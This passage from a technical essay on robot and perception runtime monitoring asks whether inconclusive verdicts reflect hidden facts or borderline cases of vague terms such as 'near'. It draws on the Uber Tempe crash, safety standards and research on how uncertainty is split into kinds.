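|---|---|---|
| Forced | "near" throughout, or "not near" throughout | false, or true |
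| Passed on | nothing, or "unclear" | ? |
| Flickering | "near" in some frames and "not near" in others | false from the first "near" |

ETL and STPL force a yes-or-no answer in borderline cases. Passing a case on as borderline requires perception software that can withhold an answer and a monitor that accepts gaps in its input. Bollig's "?" stands for a lack of knowledge, so using it for the man on the open floor would wrongly suggest that some fact about him is missing.

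Flickering occurs when the software forces a yes-or-no answer for each frame separately and the case is close to its threshold. Suppose the software's cut-off for "near" is 2.5 m, and small measurement errors make each frame equally likely to come out as "near" or "not near", independently of the others. If one "near" frame is enough to break the rule, the chance that the monitor reports a violation over ten frames is 1 − 1/1,024, or 99.9%. If the operator tries to prevent false alarms by requiring ten "near" frames in a row, the chance falls to 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. The verdict almost certainly changes, even though the man's position and the meaning of "near" stay the same.

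Unknown facts can enter the trace in the same three ways. At the glass partition, the software might always choose the closer echo, leave the entry blank or switch between the two echoes, so the pattern in the trace isn't enough to tell whether an unknown fact or a borderline case caused it.

### When the concept itself is uncertain

Some safety engineers do list uncertainty about concepts separately. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, identify seven factors that affect how well a trained system perceives its surroundings:

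| Factor | Source of uncertainty | Example for "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The concept | Does a person with one foot on the kerb count? |
| 2 | Coverage of situations in development | The training images include few wheelchair users |
| 3 | The situation itself | A van hides someone's legs |
| 4 | The sensor | The camera has a low resolution |
| 5 | The labelling | A tired worker clicks the wrong label |
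| 6 | The trained model | The network has learned the wrong features |
| 7 | Differences in operation | A knock has tilted the camera since training |

Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither in a vehicle nor riding. "Within a road" leaves it unclear whether someone with one foot on the kerb is a pedestrian, however good the camera is. Their factor 1 covers any concept that people could interpret differently. This is broader than vagueness, because two people might have exact but different definitions of "pedestrian".

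The factors also affect each other. Doubt about the concept makes developers unsure which situations to include in training and makes labellers more likely to disagree. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring this doubt by expert review or from labellers' disagreements, although labellers can also disagree because the image is unclear or because someone made a mistake.

Their framework leaves this separate factor out of the running system. They recommend assessing factors 3, 4, 6 and 7 during operation as well as development, but not factor 1. They also model the final uncertainty as the probability that each possible state of the world is the true one. A person with one foot on the kerb is in a definite state, so a system could identify that state with certainty and still be unable to determine whether the person counts as a pedestrian.

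### The woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, reconstructed how the car's software had labelled her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
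| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path, so although she was walking steadily across the road, she repeatedly appeared to be a new object standing still. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, and the operator, who had been looking down, didn't intervene in time.

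The woman was on foot, so she was clearly a pedestrian by Czarnecki and Salay's definition. Nobody who knew the facts would have called her a vehicle, so this was not a borderline case, and the labels were mistakes. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time. This suggests that better perception could have settled the question, although a simulation by the company involved is weaker evidence than an independent test.

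The software also had no label for a person pushing a bicycle, only labels for vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other" for unknown objects. When it predicted the paths of pedestrians away from a crosswalk, it did not include crossing the road as a possible goal. It might still have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB report is not entirely consistent about how the two problems were connected. One passage attributes the failure to label her a pedestrian at all to the software not accounting for jaywalkers, while another says the software could identify such pedestrians but gave them no crossing goal.

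So the changing labels reflected ignorance, and missing categories made its effects worse. A missing category is a different problem from a vague one. A warehouse robot with labels only for people and boxes will have trouble with a forklift, even when the object is clearly a forklift. The label "other" doesn't show whether the software failed to recognise a familiar kind of object or had no category for what it found.

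Hekmatnejad and colleagues use this crash to motivate their requirement that an object keep its class. Uber's log would have violated that requirement 5.2 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian's label changed from "vehicle" to "other", if she had the same identity throughout the log. The violation would have been a useful warning about the software, but the verdict alone wouldn't have shown why the label changed.

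### Do these monitors conflate unknown and borderline?

Perception monitors generally conflate unknown and borderline cases, mainly when perception software turns its output into the value of a predicate. A half-closed gripper and a badly lit one can produce the same value if the software can only assign true or false, and the same "?" if it can also leave the value blank.

A reasonable objection to this answer is that the predicate in an ETL formula, "the distance is at most 0.409", has no borderline cases. By fixing a threshold, the engineer has replaced a vague concept with a precise one, much as the warehouse operator did by defining "slowly" as under 0.3 metres per second. On this view, a perception monitor no more conflates vagueness with ignorance than a speed monitor does, so any remaining mistakes are ordinary errors and any "?" means that a fact is missing.

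The argument works for the formulas, but less well for what people use them to find out. The operator chose 0.3 metres per second, and anyone can look up that number and compare it with the robot's speed. An ETL threshold comes from fitting distances to labels for a concept such as "grasped", and Kapoor and colleagues judge a monitor correct if it agrees with the ground truth for that concept. They acknowledge that these predicates are not yet fully interpretable in human terms. The engineer may never have decided whether a half-closed gripper counts as grasping, and to find out which side of the threshold it falls on, she would have to photograph one and run the image through the encoder.

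## What can more sensing, more data or a sharper definition resolve?

The engineer can use a photograph of a half-closed gripper to see how her monitor classifies it, but not to determine whether it should count as grasping. Before she spends money trying to resolve an inconclusive verdict, she needs to know which answers are still consistent with the evidence.

### Four states of evidence, one "?"

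Suppose the warehouse staff would accept any cut-off for "near" from 2 m to 3 m. A person up to 2 m away is then near under every acceptable cut-off, and a person more than 3 m away is near under none. In between, the person is near under some cut-offs but not others, so the case is borderline.

An exact distance therefore gives exactly one of the values true, borderline and false. If the robot has only narrowed the distance down to a range, the values given by the distances in that range form the *verdict set*, which contains every value that the evidence leaves possible.

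| What the robot knows about the distance | Verdict set for "near" |
|---|---|
| between 2.4 and 2.6 m | borderline |
| either 1.0 or 4.0 m | true, false |
| between 1.8 and 2.3 m | true, borderline |
| anywhere from 1 to 4 m | true, borderline, false |

In the range from 1.8 to 2.3 m, distances up to 2 m give "true" and the rest give "borderline". None give "false", which requires a distance of more than 3 m.

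A monitor with three verdicts returns "?" in all four cases. It can return "true" only if the person is near for every combination of possible distance and admissible cut-off, and "false" only if she is near for none. But the doubt has different sources. At the glass partition, only the distance is in doubt, because a person at 1 m is near on every cut-off and a person at 4 m is near on none. For a man between 2.4 and 2.6 m away, whether he is near would still depend on the cut-off even if the robot knew his exact distance. A monitor loses this distinction if it pools distances and cut-offs into one set of possibilities, but not if it compares the cut-offs separately at each distance.

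If the robot now gets a range sensor accurate to 1 cm, the man's possible distance narrows to, say, 2.49 to 2.51 m, and he is still a borderline case. The robot can locate the woman behind the glass no better, because the new sensor still picks up the reflection. For someone previously known only to be between 1.8 and 2.3 m away, the new sensor usually leaves one value, such as "true" if she is at 1.9 m or "borderline" if she is at 2.2 m. If the robot had known only that a person was 1 to 4 m away, the new sensor could leave any of the three values.

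So better measurement sometimes leads to a verdict of "borderline". This is progress because the staff can stop measuring, but a monitor with three verdicts would still show the same "?". Correct evidence about the distance can only remove values from a verdict set, and it can never remove the last one.

The boundaries at 2 m and 3 m are more exact than the word "near". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness notes that people are unsure when twilight begins, as well as whether twilight is day or night. The staff might likewise be unsure whether a person at 2.02 m is near or borderline, and no sensor would resolve that.

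### Which remedy for which doubt?

Besides hidden facts and borderline cases, a monitor may return "?" because the run isn't over. The usual remedies differ in which of these causes they can remove.

| Remedy | Hidden fact | Open future | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another viewpoint | yes, if the fact is visible from there | no | no |
| Waiting | yes, if the fact has later effects that the monitor can observe | yes, if a deciding event arrives | no |
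| A new sensor | yes, if it responds to the fact | no | no |
| More training data | yes, if the software was misreading good sensor data | no, though predictions may improve | no, though it shows how people use the word |
| A stipulated cut-off | no, and it can create new unknowns | no | yes, for the newly defined predicate |

The obvious remedy at the glass partition is to look from another viewpoint. Once the robot passes the end of the partition, no glass separates it from the woman.

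A monitor can also select what to observe. In *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Udupa and Fu (2026) trained a monitor that could query only one of ten proximity sensors at a time. In their simulation, a robot carries a chemical between two laboratories while two obstacles move at random. The monitor estimates the probability that the robot will fail within the next few steps, either by crashing or by visiting the laboratories in the wrong order. Each sensor covers a small area and misses 15% of what it should detect.

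Udupa and Fu measured the monitor's errors with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise).

| How far ahead | Random queries | Trained monitor | Perfect view of the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 steps | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 steps | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

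Choosing the sensors well closed about 70 to 75% of the gap between random queries and a perfect view. The last column shows the errors that remained even when the monitor had everyone's present position. No sensor could remove these errors, because future positions were not yet determined, and they grew as the monitor predicted further ahead.

During training, the monitor learned to reduce the entropy of a yes-or-no question about failure. This entropy is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose someone replaced that question with "is the man at 2.5 m near?" and entered him as 50% near. The entropy would stay at 1 bit whichever sensor the monitor queried. Because the system penalizes each query, the monitor would learn to stop querying. It would also learn to stop if the question were about a hidden fact that none of its ten sensors covered, so stopping wouldn't show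 that the man was a borderline case.

### When does waiting help?

Some missing evidence is only late. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that combine reports from several machines. Suppose a monitor has to detect when two warehouse robots have both entered a closed aisle, and it has received a report from robot A but nothing from robot B. It can't tell whether B never went in or B went in and someone jammed its report, because it has the same information in both cases.

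If the monitor has to answer "violation" or "no violation" by a deadline, it must give the same answer in both situations and so be wrong in one of them. Kekatos and colleagues prove from this that no monitor facing an adversary who can suppress messages can always be correct, definite and on time. A monitor that has to be correct and on time needs a third verdict. Without a deadline, it could wait for a late report, but a report that the adversary has destroyed will never arrive.

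Engineers can at least make missing reports detectable. If each robot numbers its reports, a monitor that has received reports 5 and 7 can tell that 6 is missing. Numbering doesn't help if a robot stops sending reports, because no later report arrives to reveal the gap. Each robot therefore also has to send its latest report number at regular intervals (one short message per reporting period is enough), and the monitor needs a time limit after which it treats silence as a fault. In tests that simulated faults in a robot swarm, the full protocol never gave an unjustified all-clear, while a coordinator without these precautions gave three.

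When a verdict is inconclusive because future events are still unknown, a single event may determine whether waiting can help. Ferguson and colleagues give the example "*p* holds at the next step, or *p* holds infinitely often". After the first event, waiting one more step is worthwhile because *p* would prove the property. If *p* fails at that step, no finite number of further events can prove or refute the remaining condition, that *p* holds infinitely often.

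Waiting doesn't resolve the case of the man at 2.5 m. If he stays there, the case remains borderline. If he walks up to the robot, the monitor can report that he is near now, but not whether he was near at 2.5 m.

### Why a lasting "?" does not prove a case borderline

Bollig compares four systems whose errors an observer can't see directly. Each system sends normal signals forever if no error occurs, but they differ in what happens after an error.

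| System | What the observer sees if an error occurs | When she knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | a normal signal at the error and one more after it, then a changed signal forever | two steps later |
| S2 | normal signals forever | never |
| S3 | a blank at the moment of the error, then normal signals | immediately |
| S4 | normal signals for any length of time, then a changed signal forever | eventually, with no time limit |

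Bollig calls a system diagnosable if the observer learns of every error within some fixed number of steps. S1 and S3 are diagnosable. S4 meets only a weaker condition, because the observer will eventually learn of the error, but there is no fixed limit on how many steps this takes.

S2 is undiagnosable, so a monitor that has to report whether an error has occurred will keep returning "?" however long it runs. This doesn't make the case borderline, because "an error occurred" is as definite in S2 as in S1. A sensor on the faulty part would reveal the error as soon as it happened, whereas a sensor on the man at 2.5 m would only make the measurement more precise.

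So the number of "?" verdicts in a log is poor evidence about their cause. It is better to ask what any possible sensor could detect, including one that doesn't exist yet, because S2 defeats only the methods this observer has.

An engineer can use a model of her system to check whether she has built S2, without waiting ten million steps. Bollig shows that a system fails to reveal errors within D steps exactly when its model contains two runs, one with an error and one without, that look the same to the observer until D steps after the error. A program can search for such a pair in polynomial time. If it finds one for every D, she should add a sensor rather than wait longer.

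The new sensor doesn't have to run all the time. In *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, Cassez and Tripakis (2010) study observers that switch sensors on and off during a run. Checking whether a given observer of this kind can identify every fault also takes polynomial time. But their method for constructing the most permissive observer, which leaves open as many choices of sensors as possible, takes doubly exponential time.

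Sometimes no suitable sensor is available. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that when a safe situation and an unsafe one produce the same observations, a safety check that has to allow or refuse an action can't tell them apart by any processing during the run. The remaining options are to design the system so that the unsafe situation can't arise, or to allow only actions that are safe in both. If the observations differ slightly, the check can do better, but only in proportion to the difference.

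### Settling the verdict without finding the fact

Extra knowledge can sometimes settle an unknown verdict even if the monitor still can't observe the missing fact. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures* (Damera and Baras, October 2026) describes exactly when this happens for a monitor of robots that use ROS 2, a framework in which a robot's software runs as many separate programs that exchange messages. The monitor checks whether the running programs match the engineer's design. It can't observe everything at once, so it keeps one list of facts that it has established and a longer list of facts that it hasn't ruled out.

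If the engineer adds a constraint, such as "these two programs never run together", Damera and Baras consider every configuration that fits both the lists and the constraint. As in thorough semantics, the verdict is "pass" if all of these configurations match the design and "fail" if none does. If only some match, the verdict is "unknown", and no method with the same evidence could safely return anything else.

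A constraint therefore settles an unknown verdict exactly when it leaves at least one configuration and, of those left, either all match the design or none do. If it leaves no configurations, the evidence or the constraint must be wrong.

In their example, the design requires a fact *r*, which follows from *a* and also from *b*. In a robot, *r* might be "the planner has a source of distance data", with *a* and *b* standing for two programs that could supply it. The monitor has neither confirmed nor excluded either program, so the verdict is "unknown". When the engineer learns from a configuration record that exactly one of them is running, the verdict becomes "pass", even though she still doesn't know which one.

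Damera and Baras insist that the constraint needs independent support. The engineer can't assume that a program is running just because the design calls for it, since the monitor is supposed to check that. They also point out that a missing program can stay "unknown" indefinitely if the monitor never gathers enough evidence to rule it out, which is another way a "?" can persist about a definite fact.

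The same reasoning works for distances. If the staff know that the only places to stand behind the partition are 1 m and 1.5 m away, the woman is near in either case. A floor plan could settle the verdict without a new sensor.

It has a counterpart for borderline cases. If the operator announces that the cut-off will be at least 2.6 m, the man at 2.5 m is near before anyone has chosen the exact number. The announcement is a decision, so although it can be unwise, it can't be inaccurate in the way an out-of-date floor plan can.

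### What more training data can show

More training data helps when the sensors have recorded enough but the software misreads it. If the training images include few wheelchair users, as in one of Czarnecki and Salay's examples, adding more images of them can teach the network to recognise them. More training data can't recover what a van hid from the camera, although a network can learn to guess well from context.

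For borderline cases, more labels show more precisely how people use the word. Suppose half of all competent labellers would call the man at 2.5 m near. The share in a random sample of 100 labels would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and in a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. The estimate approaches 50%, which doesn't settle whether he is near. A larger sample could instead show that nearly everyone who works with these robots calls him near, in which case he wasn't much of a borderline case.

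Data can also help in choosing a cut-off. Traffic law contains many terms such as "sufficient distance", and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys how engineers turn them into conditions that a program can check. The thresholds come from court decisions, rules of thumb or recordings of human drivers. Recordings show what distance drivers keep, but not whether that distance is sufficient. If most drivers on a road tailgate, a threshold fitted to recordings of them would permit tailgating.

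### Why not stipulate a cut-off and be done?

An engineer who finds this too complicated can define "near" as "at most 2.5 m away", which leaves no borderline cases. Everyone can check the definition, and nobody has to argue again about the man on the open floor.

She is right that this removes "borderline" from every verdict set. But it doesn't always leave a definite answer, as the four states of evidence show:

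| Distance | No fixed cut-off | Cut-off at 2 m | Cut-off at 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 2.6 m | borderline | false | true, false |
| 1.0 or 4.0 m | true, false | true, false | true, false |
| 1.8 to 2.3 m | true, borderline | true, false | true |
| 1 to 4 m | true, borderline, false | true, false | true, false |

With the cut-off set at 2.5 m, the man standing somewhere between 2.4 and 2.6 m away changes from a borderline case to an unknown one. The more accurate range sensor, which was no use in his case before, is now worth buying. The sharper definition makes no difference at the glass partition.

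A more elaborate definition can create new unknowns. *SanDRA*, a 2025 paper on automated driving, defines the safe distance that German traffic law requires between a car and the one in front as v²/2a − u²/2b + vt, where v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a and b are how hard each can brake, and t is the rear car's reaction time. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, both can brake at 5 m/s², and the reaction time is half a second. The safe distance is 40 − 40 + 10 = 10 m. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², it is 40 − 25 + 10 = 25 m. The formula makes the meaning of "safe" clear, but whether a 15 m gap is safe depends on how hard the front car can brake, which the rear car's camera can't see.

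Even an exact definition of when a robot must stop needs a margin for sensor error, and engineers who write safety standards include one. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, has a formula for the distance at which a robot must stop. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of the main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, includes such formulas in a binding annex. The distance is a sum of terms, and *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small robot arm. A hand moving at 0.8 m/s during the 0.23 seconds that the arm needs to react and stop contributes 0.184 m. Possible errors in locating the person and the robot contribute 0.02 m each.

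### Does the new predicate serve the old rule?

The larger problem with stipulating a cut-off for "near" is that it may not serve the operator's reason for writing "whenever a person is near, move slowly". If the operator wanted the robot to always be able to stop in time, a sharp cut-off can still be in the wrong place.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot that needs about 1.90 m of separation. When its brakes weaken, its reactions slow by 60 milliseconds and its position estimates get worse, the required separation rises to about 2.86 m. The weaker brakes add 0.70 m, the slower reactions 0.156 m and the worse sensing 0.10 m. A worker at 2.0 m, who had a little room to spare before, is now 0.86 m too close. If the operator had defined "near" as within 1.9 m, the robot could drive past this worker at full speed, and the monitor would correctly report that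 the robot had kept the rule as defined.

A formula can also become outdated. ISO 13855 is a standard for placing light curtains, which are beams that stop a machine when someone breaks them. The curtain has to be far enough from the machine that a person walking at 1.6 m/s can't reach it before it stops. If stopping takes half a second, that distance is 0.8 m plus an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. But *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking robot may be approaching the curtain from the other side. If it walks at 0.5 m/s, the robot and the person together cover 1.05 m in that half second. The robot's stopping time also depends on its balance and where it is in its stride.

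The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives three criteria for judging a stipulated cut-off: simplicity, fruitfulness and how well the new definition preserves existing usage. The cut-off can't be judged true or false, because the borderline cases have no ascertainable answer for it to match. The criteria can conflict. A faster robot might need 3.5 m to stop, and a cut-off at that distance would count people as "near" whom everyone had called clearly not near. That may be the right safety rule, but it no longer makes "near" precise, and the operator would do better to drop the word.

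She could also avoid a single cut-off. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the robot stops when a person enters an inner zone, runs at normal speed when the outer zone is clear, and changes speed gradually in between. With boundaries at 2 m and 3 m, the robot would pass the man, who is 2.5 m away, at half speed. An error of 10 cm either way would change that only to 40% or 60%, so the exact cut-off matters much less. For the woman behind the glass, the same formula gives either a full stop or normal speed, depending on a fact that grading the response doesn't supply.

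In the same cells, engineers map where people stand over time and use the maps to propose new zones. They compare each proposal with the old layout on cost, production time and use of floor space. These are sensible measures, but a rule about people being "near" may also have been meant to keep workers from being startled. No stopping distance covers that purpose, and "startled" has borderline cases too.

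## Can a system tell which of the two it faces?

When a case is doubtful, an engineer would like the perception software's output to show whether it needs a new sensor or a clearer definition. Many machine-learning systems already estimate both *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. More data can remove only the epistemic kind. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), researchers in the field usually use "epistemic" more narrowly, to mean doubt about a trained model's parameters, which more training data would reduce.

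The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty cuts across the division between unknown and borderline cases, although aleatoric uncertainty and borderline cases are alike in that more measurements don't resolve them.

### A blurred photograph of a clear case

Suppose a camera with a dirty lens photographs a shape 1 m from the robot, and the shape could be a person or a stack of boxes. More photographs through the same lens would teach the network only that half of such shapes are people, so the doubt is aleatoric by the usual definition. But a clean lens would resolve it, so whether a person is near is unknown rather than borderline.

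Researchers who use the division know about such cases. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) give the example of an object hidden from view, which should produce high aleatoric uncertainty, and recommend taking a new picture. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise concedes that measuring additional features can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty in practice. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Whether an uncertainty is aleatoric therefore depends on what the analyst chooses to include in the model.

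The usual calculation doesn't help either. An engineer trains several networks on the same data, and each gives a probability that a person is near. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their average probability. The aleatoric part is the average of the networks' separate entropies, and the epistemic part is whatever remains. With two networks, three simple results are possible:

| Pattern | Network A | Network B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
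|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared doubt | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0% | 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Shared confidence | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The glass partition can produce any of these patterns. Both networks' predictions will be uncertain if they trained on many double echoes and the person was near in half of them. The predictions may disagree if the networks trained on hardly any double echoes, and both will be overconfident if both networks learned to rely on the closer echo.

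The man at 2.5 m can produce all three patterns too. Both networks will be unsure if half the people who labelled the training images called such men "near". The networks may disagree if the training images show few people at that distance. Both will be confident if a single person labelled all the images and always called such men "near". The two numbers therefore reflect the training data, and they don't show whether a fact is unknown or the man is a borderline case of "near".

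### One bit that more of the same data can't remove

Researchers disagree on how to classify the pattern in which one network answers 0% and the other 100%. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a learner that has narrowed the possible models to those two. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that still fit the data. Under a third definition, based on how much training data resembles the new case, it could be high or low.

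Kirchhof and colleagues found similar conflicts over "aleatoric". Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data will never remove the resulting error, so some researchers call it aleatoric, while others call it epistemic because a curved model would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought in all. In one school's view, practitioners use the two words only to tell each other which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

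Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover all the quantities researchers want to measure. They start instead from a decision and a loss, a number for how badly an action turns out given the truth. They define uncertainty as the loss someone expects from the action she thinks best, and its reducible part as the amount by which more data would lower that expected loss.

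This is clearer, but it requires a true answer to compare the action with. Such an answer exists for the woman behind the glass, because she is either near or not. For the man at 2.5 m, the engineer would have to supply an answer herself, perhaps by asking what a randomly chosen worker would call him, but that is a different question from whether he is near.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the standard measure of it. In the proof, a coin toss sets a hidden switch to 0 or 1. All training examples come from place A, where the labels are separate coin tosses, unrelated to the switch. The system must predict a label at place B, where the label always equals the switch.

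Knowing the switch's setting would settle the label at B, so the standard measure counts the full bit of uncertainty as epistemic. But examples from A contain no information about the switch, so no number of them would reduce that uncertainty, and by the standard definition it isn't epistemic. One observation at B would remove it completely. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that requires data from a different source.

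The problem can remain even if a few examples come from B. If one example in a thousand comes from B, a training set of 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of them.

The glass partition has the same structure, with the robot's side as place A and the other side as place B. Young's finer division is useful there, but it has no separate category for the man on the open floor. If half the workers would call him near, we would remain unsure what the next worker will say even if we knew everything else, so the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, like that of a coin toss.

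Comparing several networks can also fail to reveal that a fact is missing. Young shows that under one kind of training, all the networks converge on the best available prediction, which at B is 50%. Because they agree, the calculated epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though the uncertainty at B comes only from the hidden switch. Under another kind of training, the networks do disagree, but by how much depends on their random starting values.

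### Do the estimates separate even their own two kinds?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen methods for estimating uncertainty on two collections of photographs, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods can produce separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. These two estimates usually ranked images similarly, whereas if they measured different things, an image could easily rank high on one and low on the other. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between them was from 0.78 to 0.99 for all twelve methods (1 would mean identical rankings), and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

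The two estimates should correlate somewhat, because images that confuse people are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. de Jong and colleagues object that correlation is a poor test, since two good estimates must be correlated if the two real uncertainties are. The objection has some merit, because the 0.45 figure relies on the models' epistemic estimates.

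de Jong and colleagues instead changed one uncertainty at a time. To change the epistemic kind, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. To change the aleatoric kind, they randomly swapped between 0% and 100% of the labels. A good estimate should follow its own cause and ignore the other. This table shows the correlations for the best method on ImageNet, ignoring their signs. The first column is inferred from errors of 0.026 and 0.001 relative to a perfect correlation of 1.

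| Estimate | With its own cause | With the other cause |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | about 0.97 | 0.015 |
| Aleatoric | about 1.00 | 0.947 |

The epistemic estimate passed, but the aleatoric estimate reacted to the amount of training data almost as strongly as to the swapped labels. The result also depended on whether the networks were pretrained. When de Jong and colleagues adapted ImageNet-pretrained networks to CIFAR-10, each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the wrong cause. That is discouraging for robotics, where perception software often starts from a pretrained network. The tests also measured averages over whole datasets, whereas a monitor has to judge a single frame.

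Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that a method can tell unknown from borderline. Mucsányi and colleagues use disagreement among human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Annotators may disagree because an image is blurred or because the object lies between two categories, and the entropy of their labels is the same either way. Most methods reached a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with this mixed target.

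The same problem arises with medical images. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, trained 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods to outline structures in lung scans, head-and-neck tumour scans and photographs of the eye. Four or five doctors had outlined each image. The estimate that theory recommends for a task usually did better than the alternative, and groups of separately trained networks did best overall. But the two kinds of uncertainty remained entangled. Success at detecting unfamiliar images, which should depend on the epistemic method, often also depended on the aleatoric method.

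Christensen and colleagues blurred some lung scans to make them unfamiliar, so they expected blur to raise *epistemic* uncertainty. For the robot with the dirty lens, blur was a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. The classification differs only because the robot's network was trained on blurred images and the lung-scan network was not.

The doctors' disagreement can also have more than one cause. In the lung scans, they disagreed mainly about whether a nodule was present, and a sharper scan might settle some of those cases. They disagreed less about where a nodule ended, which may have no exact answer if the tissue changes gradually. Christensen and colleagues compare the networks' uncertainty with the doctors' disagreement at each pixel, but this measure of disagreement doesn't distinguish between the two causes. Separating them would require giving the doctors better scans and asking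 them again, which was not part of the study.

### What happens when people talk it over

Other researchers have tried to change the labels instead of predicting them. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 online workers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. In the other, they were given a written definition of a relation between a person and a place, such as having lived there, and decided whether a sentence expressed it.

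The workers first judged each text alone. The software then put them into groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two, and they discussed the text in two rounds of online chat. Afterwards each worker voted privately for one of the two labels or for "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. Some workers dropped out, which left 308 groups for the analysis, 102 of them with only two members.

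The workers also gave reasons for the disagreement. Before the discussion, 49% of those judging relations expected missing context to be a cause, compared with 4% of those judging sarcasm. Afterwards, 43% of the sarcasm workers and 28% of the relation workers blamed a fuzzy definition, meaning that people had different definitions in mind.

These reasons helped predict which groups would agree. In the statistical model, if everyone in a group blamed a fuzzy definition, the odds of agreement were about a quarter (e^−1.45 ≈ 0.23) of what they were if nobody did. Citing contradictory evidence lowered the odds by a similar amount, and calling the case a matter of personal taste lowered them more. The final model did not include missing context as a predictor.

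This is roughly what one would expect if discussion resolves ignorance more easily than vagueness. But the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so those who failed to agree may have blamed the definition because they had failed. Sarcasm cases were also no less likely to be resolved than relation cases in a model that included the other factors.

Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of why people agreed. Some workers changed their minds because a colleague pointed out a detail they had overlooked, which gave them information they lacked. Others agreed after settling how to interpret the task, which is closer to choosing a cut-off. Like Crosscombe and Lawry's simulated agents, the warehouse staff could all come to call the man at 2.5 m "near" without learning anything new about him.

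### Withholding the context, then supplying it

A better experiment adds information without adding a discussion. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, came close with two rating tasks of 50 items each. Annotators rated how toxic a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page was in one task, and how closely two words were related in the other.

Each annotator marked the whole range of ratings she found acceptable. Chen and Zhang call the average width of these ranges "ambiguity". "Disagreement" measures how much less the ranges overlap than ranges of the same widths would by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, if one person marks 0.1 to 0.3 and another marks 0.6 to 0.8, both are fairly sure, but they disagree. If both mark 0.2 to 0.8, they are unsure but don't disagree.

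Chen and Zhang first withheld the context and later supplied it. For a Wikipedia comment, the context was the comment it replied to. In a separate condition, annotators received new guidelines that other groups had written after discussing difficult items. The table shows the changes for the 10% of items that had scored highest on each measure.

| Change | Toxic comments | Related words |
|---|---|---|
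| Ambiguity, after adding context | −25.7% | −21.4% |
| Disagreement, after adding guidelines | −11.2% | −22.2% |

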